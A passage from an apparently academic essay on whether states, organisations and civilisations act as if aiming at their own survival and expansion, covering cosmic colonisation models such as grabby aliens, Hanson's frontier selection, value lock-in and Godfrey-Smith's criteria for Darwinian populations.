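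In *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* (2014), Thomas adds that a good fit is weak evidence for a model unless it fits better than a serious rival, such as one in which complex societies spread from early centres along trade routes. Turchin replies in *How Do You Eat an Elephant?* that the paper compared three alternatives, and that Egypt, Mesopotamia and North China emerged as early centres in the model even though it gave them no initial advantage. But each alternative is his own model with something removed, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection.

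Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, reports that the 2013 model produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record, and missed the sharp increase in state size after 600 BCE. Bennett's earlier model explained 60 per cent of the variation using population growth and civil war, without any ultrasocial traits. Two quite different mechanisms can therefore fit the same maps almost equally well.

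In Bennett's model, states multiply by splitting. When a state can no longer expand, its warrior class keeps growing until factions fight over what the state already has, and it splits in two. Each half has its own centre, so one of them may be able to conquer land that was too far from the old capital. The number of states can therefore grow without any ruler intending it.

Later work supports a role for both war and farming. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested 17 possible causes using Seshat, a database of past societies. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technologies, especially iron weapons and cavalry. A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on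 Seshat. An error in Seshat could affect most of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

### Whose survival an organisation serves

People inside an organisation have their own aims, which may not include its survival. When one firm buys another at a high price, the target's shareholders gain from its disappearance, while its chief executive may lose their job. Whether the target resists depends partly on which of them has more influence over the decision.

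Politicians sometimes choose to end their own state. East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, and Czechoslovakia's politicians dissolved their country peacefully at the end of 1992. Citizens can live better after their state has ended, and a ruler can keep power through policies that ruin the state. One condition for treating a group as if it had its own aim is that its members have little chance to gain at its expense, and states therefore often fail to meet it.

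Some organisations outlive their original purpose. The charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine brought the disease under control in the United States, the charity turned to birth defects in 1958, and it still exists. Its staff and volunteers had reasons to keep it going, but its skills and donor network were also useful for another cause. Its survival could have been a way to help children as well as an end in itself.

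Other organisations finish their task and close. The American government set up the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to sell the assets of failed savings banks, and it shut down at the end of 1995, a year ahead of schedule. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a group of foundations, gave away about 8 billion dollars and dissolved in 2020, as its founder Chuck Feeney had intended. Both had a task that could end, and the people in charge planned for that end.

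Members can also disagree about whether the task is finished. In 1865, as the United States was abolishing slavery, William Lloyd Garrison proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society. The members voted against him by 118 to 48, because many thought the work wasn't complete until black men could vote. The society disbanded in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying the vote because of race.

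Organisations that close after completing their task are easy to overlook because they no longer exist. Suppose 100 charities complete their tasks, and 90 close while ten find a new cause. A researcher who surveys existing charities a few years later will find only the ten, and may conclude that charities always find a reason to continue. A fair test has to start with a list of organisations made before they finished their work and follow all of them, including those that closed.

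## Why a civilisation might spread through space

A charity can close once it has finished its task, but a civilisation contains many groups with different aims, few of which have a natural end. A civilisation might spread through space because expansion would serve almost any large aim. Other stars offer energy and materials, and a civilisation settled around several stars could survive a disaster that destroyed one settlement. Holding territory would also stop rivals from using it against the civilisation.

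Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, add that a civilisation might expand even if most of its members had no interest in colonising space. Some groups would want to colonise for religious or moral reasons, and others would want to escape their government. To stop them, the government would have to send "police probes" ahead of them. A civilisation that would be content to leave the universe empty may also hurry to occupy it, because it can't be sure that other civilisations will hold back. Waltz's states face the same problem when they arm against each other out of mutual fear.

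A single determined group could start a civilisation's expansion through space, so a general lack of interest might not prevent it. If civilisations are common, that is a good reason to expect expansion somewhere. But the group may have an unusual aim, so this doesn't show that expansion would serve most aims.

### What it would take

The physicist Frank Tipler made a famous version of the argument in his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". He assumed that a civilisation able to send messages between stars would eventually build a version of von Neumann's self-copying machine with roughly human intelligence. Such a probe would fly to another star, make copies from local materials and send them on. The senders would pay for a few probes, and Tipler wrote that the rest would follow "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar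 Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). He thought the probes could fill the galaxy within 300 million years, about 3 per cent of the age of its disc. Since none seem to be here, he concluded that no other civilisation in the galaxy had ever reached that stage.

This is a strong form of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common and able to spread. In reply, Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that the probes might have bypassed our solar system because intelligent life was evolving here, or that some civilisations might build machines to hunt probes down (recounted in Kipping, 2026, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*). Duncan Forgan found in 2019 that such machines generally wouldn't reduce the number of probes much.

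The philosophical case for expansion rests on the value of the lives it would make possible. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lives of about a century, every second of delay in colonising it would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. If the stars powered computers that ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

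Bostrom concludes that raising the chance that we eventually expand matters more than expanding sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that we never expand is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His argument applies to people who think the world gets better roughly in proportion to the number of good lives in it, and who don't heavily discount the distant future. Someone who cares only about people alive today has much less reason to agree, unless some of those people will live long enough to benefit.

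Armstrong and Sandberg extend Tipler's calculation from one galaxy to every galaxy a probe could reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of panels, and each batch of collectors takes five years to make and powers the production of a larger one. Dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then send probes towards other galaxies, so a probe needs a rocket only to slow down on arrival. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself.

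| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to launch them all, using the Sun's whole output | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

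Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. A detailed design from 1980 was for a replicator weighing about 500 tonnes. With a cargo that heavy, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still a very short time for a civilisation that lasts a million years.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and dust, both of which have exponential effects. At half the assumed efficiency, the fission probe would need to weigh about 9,600 tonnes, but the launch would still need less than six days of sunlight. Dust could be a worse problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, but with ten times as much dust, only about one in 700 trillion would.

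They also calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If expansion is this easy, the lack of any sign of other civilisations is harder to explain than Tipler thought.

### Why the growth must slow down

Self-copying probes can spread exponentially only at first. Tipler told The Independent that they would multiply exponentially, "like bacteria in a culture", but bacteria in a well-stirred flask all have food around them and can divide until it runs out. A probe deep inside a settled region has only occupied stars nearby, so before long only probes near the edge can claim new ones, and the edge can't move faster than light.

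If the edge moves at a constant speed v, the region's radius after t years is vt and its volume is V = (4/3)πv³t³. The volume therefore grows at the rate

(dV/dt)/V = 3/t

The region's percentage growth rate does not depend on the probes' speed. Whether they travel at 1 per cent or 99 per cent of light speed, the region grows by 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and by 0.0003 per cent a year after a million years.

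Suppose a population fills one star system and doubles every century (about 0.7 per cent growth a year). There are about 100 stars within 20 light years of the Sun. If stars are equally dense elsewhere and the settlers advance at a tenth of light speed, they can reach 12,500 stars after 1,000 years, and their population would fill only about 1,000 of those systems. After about 1,550 years, they would need all 46,000 or so systems within reach, and growth would have to slow. Travelling at the speed of light would delay this only until about 2,800 years after the start.

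Expansion therefore can't support steady percentage growth for long, and a civilisation that needs such growth will fail wherever it goes. One that wants as many resources as possible still has a reason to expand, because the volume it occupies keeps increasing. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier but levels off further in, where resources run short. Such a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

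### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models what we should expect to see if some civilisations expand. A civilisation is "grabby" in this model if it expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and stops only where it meets another. The model's three parameters are the number of hard steps in evolution, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and the speed at which they expand.

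A hard step is a stage in evolution that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the average time between steps equals the average time left after the last one. Earth's window for completing the steps is about 5.4 billion years, from when the planet first became habitable until complex life can no longer survive. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.

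These steps make humanity's appearance look surprisingly early. If n is six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. In the model, we are early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a civilisation like ours can arise only in space they haven't taken.

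The researchers estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a typical time for one to originate. This doesn't require humans to become grabby. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, without actually jumping.

They infer the speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. Suppose one starts a billion light years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. If it advances at 90 per cent of light speed, we can see it for only about 110 million years before it arrives. At 10 per cent, we can see it for nine billion years. If such civilisations are common and we see none, they probably move fast.

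These estimates imply that grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. According to *Grabby Aliens*, the model's website, grabby civilisations appear about once per million galaxies.

Each of these estimates depends on a disputable assumption. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues from the shared history of life and Earth's surface that beings like humans were a more predictable result of evolution than the hard-steps model implies. If there were few or no hard steps, humans may not have appeared early, and no deadline is needed to explain when they did. A deadline would also be unnecessary if planets around small, long-lived stars were uninhabitable. Hanson and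 colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would notice an expanding civilisation. A survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies whose starlight had largely turned into waste heat and found no obvious cases. This is evidence against civilisations that use most of a galaxy's energy, but machines that expand quietly could escape this search. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise think that occupying the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. If so, the lack of visible civilisations is much weaker evidence of how fast anyone is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that the visible changes may be subtle, in which case astronomers should look for long circular arcs in the sky.

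The model also can't show whether most civilisations want to expand, because it assumes that some do. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a related model by S. Jay Olson of "ambitious" life that seeks as many resources as possible. Other civilisations could have different aims and remain quiet.

### A simpler calculation

Kipping removes the hard steps and keeps only the rate at which galaxies launch expanding probes, the probes' speed, and the earliest date at which anyone could launch. Let G be the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ the launch rate per galaxy, u the speed, and T the time since launches became possible. In a universe that isn't expanding, the average number of waves that reach a galaxy from elsewhere is

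X = (π/3)GλU³T⁴, where U = u

and the share of galaxies that the waves have reached is 1 − e^(−X). The power of four arises because the volume within reach grows with T³, while launches in each part of it accumulate with T. Doubling the time therefore multiplies X by 16.

If about one galaxy in a million had ever launched probes moving at a tenth of light speed, the probes would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Filling 99.9 per cent would take about ten times as many launches. These estimates include cosmic expansion and assume that launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

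We could have evolved only in a part of the universe that such probes hadn't reached, so our existence fits a nearly full universe as well as an empty one and doesn't show that launches are rare. Kipping also considers a rule that favours possible universes with more observers like us. If launches increase in proportion to the number of civilisations, a universe where civilisations arise more often gives observers more chances to appear but less room. The rule most favours a universe that the probes have filled to about 63 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way, so this is weak evidence that anyone has launched such probes.

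### Reasons to stay at home

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially, because any that try use up their resources and collapse. The surviving civilisations would be ones that grow slowly, as some human societies have done, and they may not have reached us yet.

However, filling a galaxy doesn't require exponential growth. A frontier moving at a thousandth of light speed would cross 100,000 light years in 100 million years, about 1 per cent of the age of the galaxy's disc. After the first 10,000 years, the settled volume would grow by only 0.03 per cent a year. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) adds that settlements around different stars would act largely independently, so one could collapse while others continued to spread. The sustainability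 argument is stronger if the frontier stops. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention models in which some colonies never establish others, so the spread halts and leaves large gaps.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, expect a civilisation to run into trouble before it spreads through space. They start from the finding that wages, patents and total energy use in cities grow faster than population. With an exponent of 1.2, a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much. The equation for such growth reaches infinity in a finite time, so a real city must collapse or find an innovation that resets its growth. A larger population needs the next innovation sooner. With the same exponent, a thousandfold increase in population cuts the time between resets to about a quarter.

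"Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening" suggests that a planet joined by the internet may behave like one huge city. Eventually it would need innovations faster than it could produce them and would burn out, unless it recognised the danger and chose stability over growth. The paper calls this choice a "homeostatic awakening" and cites the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone as a small example. In either case, the civilisation would not fill the galaxy.

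Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, reply that a pattern among cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. Babylon and Angkor declined, but their successors absorbed much of what they had built, and societies can learn from one another's crises. Wong and Bartlett themselves list the step from cities to civilisations as an assumption. Their mechanism also depends on rapid contact, so it would weaken after the first launches. Settlements ten light years apart would wait 20 years for a reply to a message, so they could hardly behave like one city.

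A civilisation could also stay at home because it already has what it wants. Bostrom notes that extra wealth adds little to a person's well-being once their basic needs are met. Suppose a civilisation values each doubling of its resources equally. Going from one star to the galaxy's 250 billion would take about 38 doublings, so gaining a second star would be worth about one thirty-eighth as much as gaining the whole galaxy. Spreading further also adds little safety after the first few distant settlements, which provide most of the protection, as an agent's first few copies do. A civilisation content with one star would have to move when that star died, but it could do so without spreading.

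Colonies can also become dangerous. A government 50 light years from a colony would wait a century for a reply to an order, and the colony might develop its own aims in the meantime. Suppose a civilisation faces a 1 per cent risk of attack from outsiders and founds 100 colonies to remove it. If each colony has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of turning on its founders, the total risk of attack rises to about 9.5 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg think that sending probes directly to distant targets would help preserve a shared purpose, because aims could drift over only two or three generations. The colonies could still end up with different aims.

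Expansion may also attract enemies. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that intelligent species might reasonably avoid advertising themselves in case something hostile notices. This is a reason to avoid visible expansion, though a civilisation might still spread if it could do so unseen.

The people who pay for expansion may never benefit from it. If they discount the future by 1 per cent a year, a return after 1,000 years must be about 21,000 times the cost to be worthwhile. For a galaxy a billion light years away, no return would be large enough. But a religious group, or utilitarians who count future lives as equal to present ones, might not discount at all. If others had already built solar collectors for their own use, such a group would need only a few hours of their power to expand.

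## Whether selection acts on civilisations

Even if only a few groups are willing to spend resources on expansion, their descendants will hold most of the settled space. Robin Hanson used this idea to predict what colonists would want, more than twenty years before he helped to develop the grabby aliens model. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that a long wave of colonisation will select for colonists who can keep up with its front, so those at the frontier, far from home, should come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

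His argument holds only if colonists' values differ or can change, colonies make their own decisions, and stars belong to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the wave of colonisation has travelled far enough for selection to take effect.

### Life at the frontier

In Hanson's model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Suppose each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 16 survives it. A new colony has enough resources to launch one seed immediately, and the number it could launch doubles every ten years.

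A colony that waits 40 years launches 16 seeds, of which one survives on average, and its line advances 10 light years every 60 years. A colony that waits 50 years has two surviving offspring, but its line takes 70 years to advance the same distance. After 4,200 years it has covered 600 light years, while the 40-year line has covered 700, and other colonists already hold the stars ahead of it. A colony that waits only 30 years launches eight seeds, too few to replace itself.

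Hanson proves the general result that at a stable frontier, one seed from each colony survives on average. If more survived, some colonists could use the surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and they would become the new frontier. (Chance would eventually end any single line with that average, but colonists from just behind can fill the gap.)

Making seeds tougher can greatly increase their chance of survival. If one plain seed in 16 survives the flight, shielding that halves the rate of damage raises survival to one in four, so a shielded seed is worth four plain ones. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives, the same shielding makes a seed worth a million plain ones.

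The colonists who win this race will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the wave. If the danger per light year is constant, they stay at a star at least until growth there begins to slow. But they give little weight to anything that would leave their descendants behind. Stragglers with the same values hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting societies.

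Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the thick trunks standing. A wave of colonisation could have passed us long ago and left our solar system untouched in a large, quiet region. If so, astronomers should eventually find a distant wall of activity, and perhaps rubbish where the most useful resources used to be.

The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the assumption that stragglers behind the frontier keep their ancestors' values. Where slow-burning fuel is plentiful, selection favours people who are content to burn it slowly. Hanson acknowledges that he hasn't properly considered later waves of slower colonists with different values. A second wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance.

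### Selection within and between civilisations

Some astronomers have argued that selection favours peaceful civilisations. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so peaceful ones would fill the galaxy. Sagan and Newman had made a similar case in 1983, arguing that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons.

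Both predictions can be right, depending on whether we count civilisations or the stars they settle. If 1 per cent of 500 young aggressive civilisations survive and half of 500 young peaceful ones do, five aggressive and 250 peaceful civilisations remain, so 98 per cent of the survivors are peaceful. But if each peaceful survivor settles one star and each aggressive survivor settles a million, the aggressive ones hold more than 99.99 per cent of the settled stars. The peaceful ones would hold most of them only if fewer than one aggressive civilisation in two million survived.

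*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) generalises Hanson's idea. Some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations and AI systems that control the most territory will tend to have those values. An agent that wants to spread for its own sake will probably take more space than one that worries about polluting it.

Buhler separates selection within a civilisation, where the groups with the most expansionist values gain resources and influence, from selection between civilisations, where the most expansionist take the most territory. He thinks selection within a civilisation is much stronger unless something fixes the civilisation's values early, because there is far more room for competition inside a civilisation than between a few that eventually meet. He also expects advanced AI to speed up this internal selection.

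Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. A commenter on the essay thought both effects were weak, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average, and strong selection would need many different agents competing for a long time. Buhler replies that a race into space hasn't started yet, so present-day politics is weak evidence about it. That is a fair reply, but there is still no direct evidence of the effect's size.

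### When every patient group expands

The main objection is that groups with different aims may expand in the same way. Buhler credits a version of it to Carl Shulman, who in 2012 imagined a race between "Locusts", who want only to spread, and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can spread as fast as the Locusts until no free galaxies are left, and only then start to build the societies they want.

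The Eudaimonians' aim would hardly slow them down. A probe already has to carry a huge store of technical knowledge, so instructions for what to do at the end would add very little mass. Shulman suggests a speed penalty of perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

Even a much larger handicap reduces the volume an expander reaches only slightly if nobody blocks it. An expander that is 1 per cent slower reaches 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, of the volume in the same time.

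The handicap matters more when rivals can claim stars first. Suppose two groups start 10 light years apart, one of them 1 per cent slower, and each keeps every star it reaches first. If probes can fly past occupied stars, the slower group ends up with a ball of space about 1,000 light years across, and the faster group gets everything outside it. If the slower group were slower by only one part in a trillion, its ball would be trillions of light years across, far larger than the part of the universe anyone can reach, so the two groups would divide the reachable part almost equally.

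The starting distance matters too. If the groups are separate civilisations a billion light years apart and expand at close to light speed, one that is 1 per cent slower can make up the difference by starting about 5 million years earlier. That is a short time in the history of a planet, so luck in timing could easily outweigh a difference in values.

The Price equation shows how the objection affects selection. Let z be 1 for groups that want expansion for its own sake and 0 for the rest, with equal numbers of each, and let w be the volume each group settles. If both kinds expand equally, the covariance of w and z is zero, and selection leaves the mix of values unchanged. If the second kind is 1 per cent slower and nobody blocks it, the first kind holds 50.8 per cent of the territory. If the second kind does not expand, the first kind holds nearly all of it.

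Selection can change civilisations' final goals a great deal only where the planning argument fails. If expansion helps with nearly every long-term goal, competent planners will expand whatever they finally want, so success in expanding will depend little on their final goals. Selection can still favour patience and good planning, since a group that stops expanding early to enjoy itself loses territory whatever it values.

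Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives an example in which strategy matters more than initial speed. One group launches straight for a target 200 light years away at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55 per cent and would need 361 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can launch faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The first group could also use this strategy, and when both sides plan well, Sandberg expects the group with more resources to win.

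He also points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light years would take about 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to distant galaxies and need only two or three. Even a type that leaves twice as many descendants as its rivals in each generation would grow from 1 per cent of the population to only about 7.5 per cent in three generations.

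Groups can't postpone acting on some values until the race is over, however. Suppose one group insists on checking each star for native life before it lands, which adds three years to the 60-year cycle in the earlier example. This makes it nearly 5 per cent slower at every step. If a less careful group starts 10 light years away, the careful one ends up with a ball of space about 200 light years across. Buhler describes how careful groups might instead join careless ones and try to restrain them, but expects the careless groups to push the careful ones out if they slow the project down.

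Selection can therefore act much more strongly on goals that limit how a group may expand than on goals that only determine what it does with the territory afterwards.

### What could end the selection

A civilisation might also prevent its members from competing in this way. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists three conditions that could prevent such competition: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or weapons and defences that let each power ignore its rivals. He fears that without any of these, competition will lead to an "evolutionary future" that almost nobody would have chosen.

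His historical example is farming. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won conflicts over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and nearly everyone ended up a farmer without anyone having decided that this should happen.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a rough lower limit on the probability of such a future. For example, someone might give a 60 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 70 per cent chance that strong cooperation then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence also fails to protect anyone. Multiplying these gives 21 per cent. This is a lower limit only for someone certain that competition will decide the outcome when all three are missing. Shulman's argument gives reason to doubt that, at least for what expanding groups ultimately value.

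**Value lock-in** is a state in which the goals that control a civilisation can no longer change. Human values shift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could hold values steady, because they need not age, they can correct errors in their stored goals, and their operators could reset them if those goals drifted.

Error correction can be extremely reliable. If a system keeps three copies of its goals and each digit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that two copies are wrong at a given digit is only about three in a trillion per check. This protects the text of a goal, but two distant colonies could still interpret the same text differently.

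Lock-in also has to come early, because if competition has already changed what people want, lock-in will preserve those changes. And it affects only selection inside the civilisation, which could still lose territory to others.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considers futures in which competition gradually removes everything we care about, such as play or even consciousness, because beings without these things work more efficiently. He argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, by changing what competition rewards. In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), he adds that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A singleton that stopped harmful competition could also enforce terrible values.

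A singleton would have to establish its rules before colonists spread out. Sandberg notes that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad rules, or none, could lead to great waste once colonies lose contact. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) likewise says that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

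Banning colonisation would be simpler than governing distant colonies. Hanson explains in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a world government might want a ban because self-governing colonies could let their populations explode, change their values or undercut industries at home, and so undo whatever the government had achieved. But he thinks a single lasting failure to enforce the ban could undo all its successes, because one group that escapes can fill the space everyone else has left empty.

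If a ban on leaving has only a one in 1,000 chance of being broken each century, it has about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. A ban that is sometimes broken might even strengthen selection on values. Groups with many different aims would leave if there were no ban, but most of those who break one will care more about expanding than about the law. The desire to expand would then correlate more closely with expansion.

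### The social organism

All of this treats a civilisation as something that competes and grows like an animal. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer compared societies to animals in "The Social Organism" (1860). He pointed out that both grow from small beginnings, develop specialised parts that depend on one another, and outlive their individual units. He also likened trade routes to blood vessels and telegraph wires to nerves.

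Spencer also saw differences. People can move about, unlike most cells in a body, and each person has feelings while society as a whole has none. He concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley replied in 1871 that if a society really were like a body, its government should control its citizens as closely as a brain controls muscles, which is the opposite of the small government Spencer wanted. Because the analogy can be used to support either policy, it is a poor guide to choosing between them.

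Later critics asked what the comparison explained. In 1935 the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown, who used the comparison himself, conceded that a society can change its whole structure and carry on, while a pig can't turn into a hippopotamus. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in the 1980s that an institution's benefits to society don't explain why it exists unless we can identify a process by which those benefits keep it going. Selection could be such a process, but anyone who proposes it has to show that it took place.

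Spencer's comparison also mixes the question of whether a society is like an organism with the question of whether natural selection can act on it. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* describes Godfrey-Smith's distinction between organisms and Darwinian individuals, which must be able to reproduce and belong to a population that evolves by natural selection. A mule is an organism but almost never reproduces. A society could have closely connected parts, as Spencer thought, even if selection cannot act on it.

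### Godfrey-Smith's conditions

Boudry and Friederich applied a framework from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) to AI systems, and it can also be applied to civilisations. Godfrey-Smith grades populations by features such as how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits, how much members vary, and how far one member's success reduces another's. For a unit made of smaller units that can reproduce, it also matters how well integrated the whole is.

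| | Fidelity of inheritance | Variation | Competition | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial cell | High: daughter cells get nearly identical DNA | High in a large population | Strong where cells share food | High: most parts are copied only when the cell divides |
| Ant colony | Fairly high: new queens carry their parents' genes | High: colonies differ in genes and behaviour | Often strong, over food and nest sites | High if the workers are sterile, lower if they lay eggs |
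| State | Low: new states borrow from several others | High, but among only a few hundred states | Over land and trade, though conquest is now rare | Partial: citizens can leave and have aims of their own |
| Civilisation | Unknown: no known offspring | Unknown: one known case | None observed | Low in the known case, which contains rival states |

In *Philosophy of Biology*, Godfrey-Smith uses ant colonies, bee colonies and lichens to illustrate how hard it can be to say what counts as an organism. Human bodies clearly count, while a school of fish is little more than a collection of individuals. Some sea anemones form colonies that fall in between, with separate members for fighting and breeding but little coordination beyond close neighbours. States are probably closer to these colonies than to a human body. Gardner and Grafen's result is another reason for caution, since they could guarantee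 group adaptation only where members have little to fight over.

Inheritance is the biggest problem for the idea that selection acts on states. A new government may model its courts on one country's and its voting system on another's, and may later influence both countries. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* contrasts this kind of change with biological descent, which runs in only one direction. Officials also choose what to copy. According to *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, Godfrey-Smith thinks transmission is less Darwinian the more it depends on the intelligence of individuals. Selection among states can still matter, because good ideas may spread and make further improvements easier to find, but it works less like selection among bacteria.

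Competition is a further problem for the idea that selection acts on civilisations. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition to reproduce is central to the clearest cases of natural selection. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* says that the members of a Darwinian population must affect one another's fitness. Two civilisations that never meet don't affect each other's fitness, even if one settles a million galaxies and the other none. If they meet, they compete for territory, but that alone doesn't give either of them offspring.

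Godfrey-Smith also asks how far success depends on a member's own character rather than on outside events. A civilisation that gets more territory because its planet formed earlier was lucky, and its values may have had nothing to do with its success.

### Colonies as offspring or as growth

Space colonies might eventually be the offspring that civilisations lack. Godfrey-Smith says that in reproduction, one or more existing individuals bring about a new individual of the same kind. Reproduction can be hard to tell from growth. A grove of quaking aspen may look like thousands of trees but share one root system, so some biologists count it as a single plant. Similarly, a colony that took its orders and supplies from home would be part of a growing civilisation.

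A colony 50 light years away would probably have to govern itself, which makes it a better candidate for an offspring. It might not even need settlers. Retroviruses reproduce by getting a cell to build new viruses, without passing on any of their own material, so a civilisation could perhaps reproduce by sending instructions to machines already in place. If it only persuaded another civilisation to adopt its customs, it would be changing an existing society, and it is doubtful that this would count as reproduction.

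Even then, the civilisation itself may not be reproducing. Godfrey-Smith asks whether a buffalo herd that grows and splits in two has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. The same question applies to a colony whose settlers simply have children and build what they need.

In Hanson's model, selection acts on colonies and the groups that launch them, all of which may descend from one civilisation. Neighbouring colonies can compete for the same stars and pass on their habits, so they could resemble a Darwinian population much more closely than civilisations that arose on different planets do.

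Historians sometimes describe one civilisation as the offspring of another. Arnold Toynbee, in *A Study of History*, described Western civilisation as the offspring of the Graeco-Roman world. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin objected that Toynbee's civilisations were loose collections of unrelated things rather than unified systems. Western civilisation also took much of its religion from Judaea and its numerals from India, by way of the Arab world, so it has no clear set of parents.

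We know of only one planet-wide civilisation, and it has founded no independent colonies. In a population of one, the covariance in the Price equation is always zero. Selection among groups, firms and states may explain some of the changes in human civilisation, but selection among civilisations can't explain any of them unless there have been others.
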